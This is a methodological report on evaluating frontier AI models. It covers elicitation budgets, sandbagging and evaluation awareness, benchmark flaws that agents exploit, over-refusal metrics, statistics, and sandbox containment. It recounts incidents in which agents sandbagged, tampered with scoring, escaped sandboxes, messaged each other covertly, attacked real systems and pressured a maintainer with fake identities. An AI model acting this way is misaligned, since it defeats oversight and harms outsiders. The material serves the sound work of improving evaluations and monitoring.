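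AISI then varied the token budget across a wider set of benchmarks in *More compute, more capability*. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens produced gains of about 25% on two software-engineering benchmarks. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. This matters for biological evaluations because a model has few ways to check written advice about a laboratory procedure.

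A model with too small a token budget fails the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a cyber range called "The Last Ones" would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model it tested finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across cyber and software tasks, the tokens needed grew roughly in proportion to human working time, with a fitted exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long would then need five to ten times as many tokens. This gives evaluators only a rough first guess at a budget, because individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

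When a threshold is stated in hours of human work, whether a model reaches it also depends on the token budget. AISI measured the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. A team that keeps last year's budget so that scores remain comparable may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

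A low fixed budget can still be right for comparing models. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models on 1,148 simulated networks with the same prompt and tools, one attempt per condition, and limits of 300 turns and one hour. Refusals and exhausted budgets counted as failures. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 23.5% of the attacks when the testers supplied the target services and their known vulnerabilities, but this is poor evidence that the model cannot carry out the rest.

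### Keeping the final items separate

To help evaluators tell real improvements from lucky ones, the Network recommends splitting the test items into three sets that do not overlap:

- an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, for trying things by hand and reading what the model does;
- a tuning set, typically 70 to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts, settings and tools;
- an evaluation set, typically 20 to 30%, which the team leaves alone until tuning is finished and then uses for the reported score.

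The Network considers tuning on the final items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Some prompts score well by luck, so the best prompt's score tends to overstate its true success rate. Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on 25 items, and every prompt has a true success rate of 40%. Each score has a standard error of about 10 points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will average about 58%. The bias would usually be smaller in practice because real prompts tend to succeed on the same items. Scoring the chosen prompt on a fresh set of items removes it.

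Unlike most faults at this step, this error raises the score. It still matters, even to someone worried only about false reassurance, because the team would wrongly believe it had found a powerful prompt and might stop looking for one that works.

The percentages are only a starting point, and the Network notes that the number of items in a set matters more than its share of the total. With 5,000 questions, a tuning set of a few hundred may be enough. With ten cyber ranges, a final set of 20 to 30% would hold two or three, far too few for a stable score, so a team may do better to tune on other ranges and save all ten for the final test. If the model completes a dangerous task during tuning, the team should still report it. The success can't count toward the final score, but it refutes a claim that the model can't do the task.

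### Refusals and sandbagging

Plain refusals are fairly easy to find, but a model may also refuse by giving a vague or partial answer that an automatic grader marks as a failed attempt, so someone has to read a sample of the failures. The report should show how far refusals could have changed the result. If a model solves 30 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20, its score is 30% with refusals counted as failures and 37.5% with them left out. It could have been as high as 50% if the model was able to solve every task it refused. If the threshold lies between 30% and 50%, the team can't tell which side the model is on, and should rerun the refused tasks on a helpful-only version.

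Sandbagging is harder to detect than a refusal because the model just gives a wrong answer. Evaluators can test for it by comparing the model's scores with and without a reason to do badly. A lower score when the model has that reason suggests deliberate underperformance. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could pursue a long-term goal.

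GPT-5.5 did not sandbag in Apollo's test, as OpenAI describes it. Apollo gave the model a context indicating that high scores might lead developers to remove its knowledge or block its deployment. The model still scored 100% on both versions of one question set and 99.6% on a separate task involving strategic deception. Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs that the model's reasoning identified the task as an alignment evaluation in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to sandbag, compared with 0% of the counterfactual samples without that reason.

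This contrast suggests that the incentive revealed to the model that it was being tested. GPT-5.5 may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have recognised a test for sandbagging and behaved well. The near-perfect scores show that it did not hide its ability on these questions, but not how it would act under an incentive it believed was real. Deliberate failure would also be much harder to spot on a hard cyber task, where honest failure is common, than on these questions, which the model can answer.

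A model may show fewer signs of evaluation awareness because it recognizes tests less often or because it mentions them less often. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment evaluations in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint, and either explanation could account for the difference. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. It added that a traditional pre-release test cannot determine whether this has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A model's reasoning can also be hard to interpret. In one training experiment, OpenAI found reasoning about the test so elaborate that it could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment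 evaluation.

Sometimes the right conclusion is that the evaluation is not ready. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second one two days later. According to a forum post by Ivanov, which quotes Anthropic's model report, the model was so aware of being evaluated that Apollo cited this as a reason it could not properly assess the model's alignment. A capability test can still be useful if the model scores highly despite such awareness, but awareness undermines the result of a test of how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

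### When elicitation is enough

There is always another prompt to try, so the plan needs a stopping rule. AISI is developing "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more compute still lets the model complete harder tasks. A team could stop when doubling the budget again adds less than, say, two points to the score and the last few changes to prompts and tools have made no difference on the tuning set. Before the team stops, someone should read the failed runs for faults that are easy to fix.

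A curve can also level off because few unsolved tasks remain. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. A larger token budget could add little to those scores, so the team would need harder tasks to find the models' limits.

Evaluators can also use cost per success to choose a budget. AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls at first as the budget grows, because more attempts succeed, and later rises as tokens go into runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is the cheapest way to succeed through repeated attempts. An attacker who can try only once, because the victim would notice a failure, might sensibly pay for a much larger run. That budget would then be too small for the test.

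OpenAI and AISI both say that evaluators should report the score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when money or time runs out. The report should include the harness, the budget and the gain from the last budget increase. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 10 million tokens, 24% with 20 million and 28% with 40 million, and the threshold is 40%. If the pattern holds, the model reaches the threshold after three more doublings, at 320 million tokens. At AISI's average of $10 for a 50-million-token run, that would cost roughly $64 per attempt. The team can say that the model stayed below the threshold at 40 million tokens, but it can't conclude that the model would stay below it for an attacker with a few hundred dollars.

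The decision rule also needs a margin for what the team did not find. According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU Code requires developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging through elicitation and to include safety margins when deciding what risk is acceptable. The requirement does not specify how wide the margin should be. The slope of the curve is a reasonable guide, since a score that rises steeply with effort needs a wider margin than one that has stayed flat over several doublings of effort.

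The main objection to extensive elicitation is that it can represent an attacker who does not exist. A team of specialists with a custom harness and 100 million tokens per attempt may succeed where a criminal with a chatbot would fail. AISI's protocol addresses this by matching elicitation to types of attackers, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. The test environment can also overstate the danger. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that relevant tests now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack.

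The objection is strong for claims about how much harm a particular group could do. It is weaker for a developer's claim that a model lacks a capability, because harnesses become more widely available and token prices fall while the model remains in use, so an attacker's money will buy more a year after release. For a claim about a model acting on its own, the relevant budget is the computing power the model could obtain, which could be very large inside a developer's own systems. A team can meet the objection by testing at several budgets, including the one it thinks a real attacker would have, and reporting the results at each. If it tests only at the smaller budget, it has to assume what a test at the larger one would have found.

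## Checking that the tests measure what they claim

Strong elicitation gives a model more chances both to solve a task and to find a flaw in it. A model with a command line and a budget of 50 million tokens may come across the answer file or discover that the scoring script accepts an empty reply. The team therefore has to check the tests as carefully as it checked the model.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) asks what researchers measure in AI evaluations and what claims those measurements support. In her example from biology, a paper claims that a treatment suppresses production of a protein because treated cells contain less of it. The cells might instead be breaking the protein down faster. Similarly, a model that passes a hacking test may have hacked the target, remembered the answer or tampered with the score.

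### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Scoring is hardest for agents because their work ends in a program, a booking or a changed file instead of a multiple-choice answer. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem to two conditions. *Task validity* means a model can complete the task if and only if it has the target ability. *Outcome validity* means the scoring reports success if and only if the model has completed the task.

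τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, fails both. Some of its tasks are requests the agent should turn down, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring only checks that the records are unchanged at the end. An agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks. They make up 38% of the airline set, so it beats an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored 35%.

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. It has 43 items, but an evaluation needs only the outcome items that fit its scoring method.

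| Part | Where it applies | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Task validity | Tools | The prompt gives the correct versions; outside services stay available within their rate limits; the run stops if a service fails |
| Task validity | Environment | Nothing remains from earlier tasks; the agent cannot reach the answers; the setup is reproducible and frozen |
| Task validity | Implementation | The answers and setup are correct; an automatic solver can complete the task; someone has looked into odd pilot results |
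| Outcome validity | Matching text | The scoring allows for equivalent wording, extra words and negation; guessing or listing every possible answer does not work |
| Outcome validity | AI graders | There is evidence of accuracy, consistency and agreement with people; the grader resists manipulation |
| Outcome validity | Testing code | The test cases are correct and cover edge cases, varied inputs and all relevant parts of the program; results do not change at random |
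| Outcome validity | Checking the final state | The scoring accepts every state that success could produce, looks for unwanted changes, and cannot be satisfied by a trivial change |
| Outcome validity | Multistep reasoning | The task states the answer format; guessing rarely works; the quality measure is hard to exploit |
| Reporting | All evaluations | The report covers data and code, contamination, the ability measured, known flaws and their effect, statistical uncertainty, and baselines |

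They then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD, Cybench, MLE-bench, GAIA, τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

The most serious error was in SWE-Lancer, a set of software jobs. It kept its tests in a password-protected archive that an agent could overwrite without the password. An agent could replace each test with a statement that is always true and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Like the 38% on τ-bench, this is the score an agent could get by exploiting the flaw. It doesn't mean that the models on the leaderboard did so.

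Other figures come from work agents actually produced. KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips on random numbers, but always in arrays of the same shape, so it passes programs that would fail on other shapes. Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs from an earlier project and found the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points. In WebArena, which tests agents on websites, faults in text matching and an unchecked AI grader inflated scores by 1.4% to 5.2%.

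OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated performance. Changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that this lowered one leading agent's score by 28 percentage points. That is the largest error the broken tasks could cause, since they make up 28% of the section.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit real vulnerabilities in web applications. For one type of attack, the scoring checked for a SLEEP command in the database log. An agent could pass by writing the command anywhere in its query, even if the database never ran it, which inflated performance by 32.5%. In another attack, the agent had to make the web application contact a forbidden server. Agents succeeded suspiciously often in trial runs because they could contact the server themselves over a shared network.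 Blocking this direct access lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the repairs removed an overestimate of 33 percentage points.

A team can also apply the checklist to its own new benchmark, as *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does for tests of AI agents on scientific problems. A pilot run on unmodified code repositories exposed shortcuts, which the researchers then closed. A separate agent now computes each score on data the tested agent cannot reach. Another agent looks for cheating, and the researchers checked it against human judgement. In their self-assessment, they report one main gap, the lack of a baseline from human researchers, so readers can't use the scores to compare AI agents with humans.

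### Whether the task is relevant to the danger

A benchmark can meet every item on that checklist and still test an ability that has little to do with the risk. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, address this problem with examples from cybersecurity. They worked at Pattern Labs, a firm that has since changed its name to Irregular. They recommend that an evaluation have six qualities:

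- a realistic task, even if it covers only a small part of an attack;
- no copy of the task in the model's training data;
- an explicit level of difficulty, with a clear relation to the threshold;
- a clear subject, since "writing malware" and "writing code that evades the three most common detection products" are different tests;
- high signal density, meaning that the result gives more information than pass or fail, for example through checkpoints along the way;
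- a scoring method that fits the decision.

Several evaluations have used problems from CSAW, a cybersecurity competition for human teams. Some of these problems are general computer-science puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze. A model could solve them without being more useful to an attacker, so including them makes a cyber score harder to interpret.

Difficulty is also easy to misjudge. A common measure is how long the first human team took to solve a problem, but with some cryptography problems a team may see the solution at once and then wait hours while its program tries a huge number of keys. Gekker and colleagues recommend listing every kind of output that would pass, so that the test's designers can rule out easier routes than the one they intended. For an agent with many tools, such a list will rarely be complete.

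The right scoring method depends on the threat. Completion of the whole task is a sensible measure if the worry is a model attacking alone. But if the worry is a model helping a human attacker, one that completes nine steps out of ten may be very dangerous, because the human can do the tenth. Giving credit for each step would reflect this danger, while a pass-or-fail score would be zero.

These qualities can conflict. Internet access can spoil a test of finding new vulnerabilities by letting the model look up the answer, but removing it makes the test less realistic, since real attackers have the internet. Using a newly written vulnerability avoids most of this conflict but costs more. Gekker and colleagues also recommend some overlap between the tasks in a suite, so that one lucky or unlucky result matters less. They offer this as practitioners' advice and say that testing it experimentally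 would be valuable future work.

### What a pilot run can reveal

Many faults show up in a small trial before the main run, if the team knows what to look for.

Reward hacking usually starts with a gap between the task and what the scoring checks. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which a model had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. An easy check is to run deliberately useless agents, such as one that does nothing, one that submits every possible answer, and one that only tries to change the scoring files. Any points these agents earn come from flaws in the test. Someone should then read the runs in which the real model succeeded, particularly on tasks that looked too hard for it.

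Reading the successful runs cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6. The effect was much larger for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable.

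Counting a hacked attempt as a failure is reasonable for comparing models, but it doesn't show that the model couldn't have completed the task without the hack. Before claiming that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the team should close the loophole and run those tasks again. In a cyber evaluation, the hack may itself show a worrying skill, which the team should report as a separate finding.

Contamination can come from close copies of the tasks as well as the tasks themselves, and it is sometimes visible in the transcript. Gekker and colleagues cite a case in which a model had to extract hidden text from a file and wrote out a command with its correct output before it had interacted with the file. OpenAI recommends checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A team can also change incidental details, such as names and numbers, and see whether the score drops.

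Gekker and colleagues suggest that a new task is different enough from an old one if recognising the connection between them is harder than solving the new task, though they admit this is difficult to establish in practice. Whether contamination matters also depends on the claim. If a model uses an exploit it has memorised, that doesn't show it can discover one. But if the claim is that a model cannot give a novice dangerous instructions, it doesn't matter whether the instructions come from memory or reasoning.

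Broken tasks have wrong answers, missing files, unreliable services or scoring that depends on details left out of the instructions. The team can find them by having a person or an automatic solver complete each task with exactly what the model will get. It should repeat this check before each new round of testing, because tasks that depend on live websites can break after release, as OSWorld's did.

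Even careful human review can miss such faults. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software, and people had reviewed its tests by hand. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, the 27.6% that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

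The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones that models tended to fail. It amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16%. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore have scored as low as 84%, and a score well above that might be a sign that the model had memorised the particular solutions the tests accept.

The same benchmark's tests also accept some incorrect fixes. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed the tests for 5.2% of the problems without a correct fix, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong. A team therefore needs to audit a sample of both failures and successes, to find good work that the tests reject and bad work that they accept.

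A benchmark becomes *saturated* when the best models score so highly that it no longer separates them. The simplest check is to run the strongest model already available. If it solves nearly everything, a new model's high score shows only that it is at least as capable as the hardest tasks require. If those tasks are well below the threshold, the team can't tell whether the model is just above that level or far beyond the threshold. A test that no model can begin to solve is just as uninformative about progress, so Gekker and colleagues recommend including some tasks below the threshold to show how fast models are approaching it.

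### Checking the grader

When no program can check an answer, evaluators often use another language model as the grader. These graders can make simple mistakes. In WebArena, the correct response to some tasks was "N/A", and the AI grader accepted an empty reply as equivalent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends comparing a grader's results with human judgements on a representative sample. Evaluators might also use several graders or scoring guides and measure how well they agree, it suggests.

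Overall agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. Let t be the true success rate, a the share of real successes that the grader accepts, and e the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. The measured success rate is then

a × t + e × (1 − t).

If a model's true success rate is 2%, and the grader accepts 90% of successes and 5% of failures, the measured rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. Almost three-quarters of the recorded successes are false, although the grader agrees with human judges about 95% of the time. A grader that failed every answer would agree with the judges 98% of the time but never detect the ability.

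A random sample of 100 answers would contain only about two real successes, too few to estimate a. The team should therefore have experts check a batch of answers the grader accepted and a batch it rejected, and add some answers known to be correct. If successes are rare enough, it may be less work for people to check every one.

### Safety evaluations need a different measure

An extra difficulty with safety evaluations is deciding what counts as a good result. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes the basic question in a safety evaluation as whether the model did the right thing given a specific input. The inputs include harmful requests and innocent ones that risk accidental harm, such as a question about a drug dose.

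Many tests use the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines, because refusals are easy to count. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan) reports Anthropic's objection that a model could get an excellent score by refusing every message about suicide, while failing to support a person in crisis or direct them to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that would enable harm. If a test only counts refusals, that kind of answer would pass or fail depending on how the grader read it.

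Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones, which is called *over-refusal*. The second rate matters because harmless requests are far more common. For example, if 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful, and new training cuts compliance with harmful requests from 2% to 1% but raises over-refusal from 0.1% to 1%, the model gives 10 fewer harmful answers per million requests and refuses about 9,000 more harmless ones. A test that reports only the first rate would miss those extra refusals. They may be worth it if the harmful answers would help someone make a weapon, but probably aren't if the answers would contain bad language.

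Developers can reduce over-refusal considerably. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* reports 45% fewer unnecessary refusals in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a standard that penalises refusals, since customers dislike them, but its argument about a person in crisis is still sound.

Judging whether an answer was appropriate is harder than counting refusals. Anthropic suggests that specialists in measurement work with experts in the subject, who can say which risks are realistic and what a good answer looks like. It also warns that seemingly minor choices can change the results, such as the order of the options or whether a question is multiple-choice or open-ended. A pilot can test for this by asking the same questions in several formats. If the ranking of two models changes with the format, the team can't yet claim that one is safer.

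### Conversations that escalate

Most single-prompt tests grade only one reply. Anthropic points out that people often extract harmful information gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Someone might begin with a general question about laboratory safety and then ask for slightly more detail each time, without sending any message that looks alarming on its own.

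Anthropic's own results suggest that the difference can be large. An unofficial copy of its post *Protecting well being of users* gives scores for how well Claude models respond to users who may be at risk.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single message | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Longer conversation | 56% | 86% |
| Continuing an older conversation partway through | 36% | 91% |

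The two models' safety scores differ by 1.4 points on single messages and by 30 points in longer conversations. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake, but that alone probably doesn't explain why Opus 4.1's score drops to 56%. If it had an independent 2.8% chance of failing at each message, its score would take about 20 messages to fall that far. The longer conversations may also have been harder from the start, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from escalation.

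Tests that span several turns of conversation need a simulated user. A fixed script is easy to repeat, but it can't adapt to the model's replies as a determined person would. Another language model can adapt, but then each conversation is different, so the team needs more of them for a stable score. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a mixture of clear violations, ambiguous cases and extended conversations, graded by models with additional human review.

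The best check on a safety evaluation is to compare its results with the model's behaviour in real use. In a study OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. This was surprising, since one would expect models to behave better when they detect that they are being tested. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models, but its failure rate was a poor estimate of how often they would fail in practice. Teams can't make this comparison before a model's first use, so they have to rely on results from earlier models.

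### How many tasks a score needs

Even a valid test gives an uncertain score if it has too few tasks. For n independent tasks and a success rate p, the 95% range is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose the threshold is 40% and a model solves 15 of 50 tasks, or 30%. The range runs from about 17% to 43%, so the team can't say the model is below the threshold. With 60 successes in 200 tasks, the score is still 30%, but the range narrows to between 24% and 36%, which would support that claim.

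Repeating the same tasks is not as good as adding new ones, because a model that solves a task once will often solve it again. If ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task, m attempts at each of n tasks are worth about

n × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tasks. With 20 tasks, ten attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5, the 200 attempts are worth only about 36 tasks. A score of 30% would then have a range of about 15% to 45%, and the threshold would be inside it again.

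METR estimated the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If a developer had set a threshold at four hours, this result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it.

The Network recommends power analysis, a calculation of how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. A team needs roughly 290 independent tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 30% one. It can use fewer if it compares the models task by task. Most suites of long cyber or biological tasks are smaller than that, so they can usually detect only big differences.

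Detecting rare failures in safety evaluations requires even larger samples. In Anthropic's tests, Claude models refused between 0% and 0.075% of benign requests. At a rate of 0.075%, a test with 1,000 benign requests would find no refusals about 47% of the time. The team would need about 4,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

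## Checking that the test environment is safe

A well-designed test can still cause harm while it runs. A dangerous-capability evaluation gives a capable model tools, a goal and a large budget, often with its safeguards turned off. In a cyber evaluation, the goal is to break into a computer system. If the model can also reach real systems, little may stop it from attacking them.

Evaluators usually contain the model with a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that carries out the actions the model requests, such as running a program. According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the sandbox limits which outside systems those actions can reach. In the summer of 2026, cyber evaluations at three organisations still affected outsiders. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, Irregular left one open by mistake, and AISI allowed internet access without explaining how the models could use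 it.

### A broken barrier at OpenAI

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access in these tests, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models in training began leaving messages for one another on the service in May, and later that month exploited it to get online. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed the service, and OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt it. The leaders of that response didn't know agents had been using the service to exchange messages, so cyber evaluations resumed, and by 8 July agents were online again.

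On 11 July, agents ran code on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They were looking for solutions to ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring would also check their method. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check the method, so the attack earned them no extra points.

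The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after this activity began and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they no longer worked.

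Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings or failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

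### A misconfigured barrier at Irregular

Irregular told models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it on, so models didn't need a sophisticated escape to reach real websites. In one scenario, the model had to help a malicious employee reach a company's production database. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that engineers invented a company name and checked whether anyone was using it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. In a small fraction of runs, models attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation, and some reached its production database.

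Irregular says that its customers' disclosures all stem from this one issue. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. In one of them, a model published a malicious software package that real machines downloaded and ran. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

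The false statement about internet access probably made the problem worse. If evaluators tell a model that it is offline, the model has good reason to treat any website it can reach as part of the exercise.

### An unclear instruction at AISI

AISI deliberately turned on internet access so that agents could download tools and work as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one challenge across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. About a fifth of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, but that figure is a poor estimate of the model's general tendency because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

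In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. It didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. Errors in some prompts led agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its scope, although agents with correct instructions misbehaved too. The first unsanctioned actions were on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

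### What would have prevented each failure

Clearer instructions would have helped most at AISI, but later evidence suggests they wouldn't have been enough. In September AISI reported a test of GPT-6 Astra on a simulated internet, with its cyber classifiers off. In the same test GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned software supply chain attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its attempts and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

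Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval. Automated replies should therefore deny any request to go outside the scope, or end the run. Clear instructions don't contain the model, but they are still necessary, partly because without them evaluators can't tell a disobedient model from a confused one.

A simple test would have caught Irregular's mistake. Before each run, someone tries to reach an outside address from inside the environment, and the run goes ahead only if the attempt fails. OpenAI's sandbox would probably have passed this test, because it blocked direct access. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws in the package service. To have a chance of finding such flaws, testers have to attack every shared service the sandbox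 can reach, preferably with the help of a model about as capable as the one they plan to evaluate. They may still miss a flaw, so the environment also needs a second barrier and someone watching the run.

### A go or no-go list

The three incidents suggest seven conditions. The team should treat each as a gate.

| Item | Go only if | Incident it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scope stated to the model | The prompt says what the model may attack, how it may use the internet, and that it may stop if the task seems impossible; these statements match the real setup | AISI, at least in part; Irregular's false statement |
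| Isolation verified by test | Someone has tried to get out since the last change to the environment, including through shared services | Irregular; possibly the Hugging Face breach |
| Credentials | Each run has only the access it needs, and that access expires when the run ends | The later stage of the OpenAI incident, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters |
| Live monitoring | A monitor follows every run as it happens and can block actions outside the scope | All three |
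| Stop conditions | The plan lists events that stop all related runs, such as any unplanned internet access | The Hugging Face breach, about six weeks early |
| Authority to stop | A named person on duty hears of every such event and can stop the runs without further approval | The Hugging Face breach |
| Notification | The plan says who will warn affected outsiders and the model's developer, and how soon; records show which setup each run used | None in advance, but it would have limited the harm in all three |

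Strict limits on credentials would not have prevented everything in that row, because agents also used Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed on the public internet. Only blocking internet access could have kept agents from getting those.

The checklist includes the item on authority because of what happened at OpenAI between May and July. People had seen the warning signs, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage treated it as an ordinary security problem. If a written rule had required OpenAI to stop all related runs after any unplanned internet access, the team that noticed such access in May wouldn't have had to work out how serious it was. Such rules are easier to agree on before a test than during one. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to deliver its results, so every pause during a run uses up much of that time.

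Notification can be slow even after a quick response. AISI contained its incident on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August. An evaluator also needs to know whom to warn. SC Media suggests that customers ask whether an evaluator could identify the runs that used a faulty setup if it discovered the fault months later.

### Why monitoring is difficult

Irregular's models went wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts in full has about a 3% chance of seeing a run that went wrong, but a programme of 10,000 runs has about a 63% chance of including at least one.

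Automated monitors can scan everything, but in a cyber evaluation the permitted behaviour also looks like an attack. Suppose a monitor catches every real breach and wrongly flags 1% of normal runs. If one run in 10,000 is a breach, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one, and checking them at half an hour each will take about 50 hours. Evaluators can avoid some of this work by monitoring where the traffic goes as well as what the model does. In a closed range, any connection to an outside address is suspicious, however innocent it looks. Ordinary security alerts of this kind, for unusual credential use and unusual data transfers, uncovered the incidents at OpenAI and AISI.

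OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's current system, which combines several methods. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A real attack could therefore continue for an hour. That may be too long, since one agent in the July incident gave another a six-minute deadline to act. OpenAI eventually wants severe cases to trigger an automatic shutdown.

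The system adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. Outside evaluators would struggle to copy the first stage because few of them can see a closed model's internal activity. They can still monitor its network traffic and the actions it takes through its tools.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitor, which it had not been running on these evaluations, would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use a type of breach that the monitor's designers had not yet seen.

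### What the organisations changed

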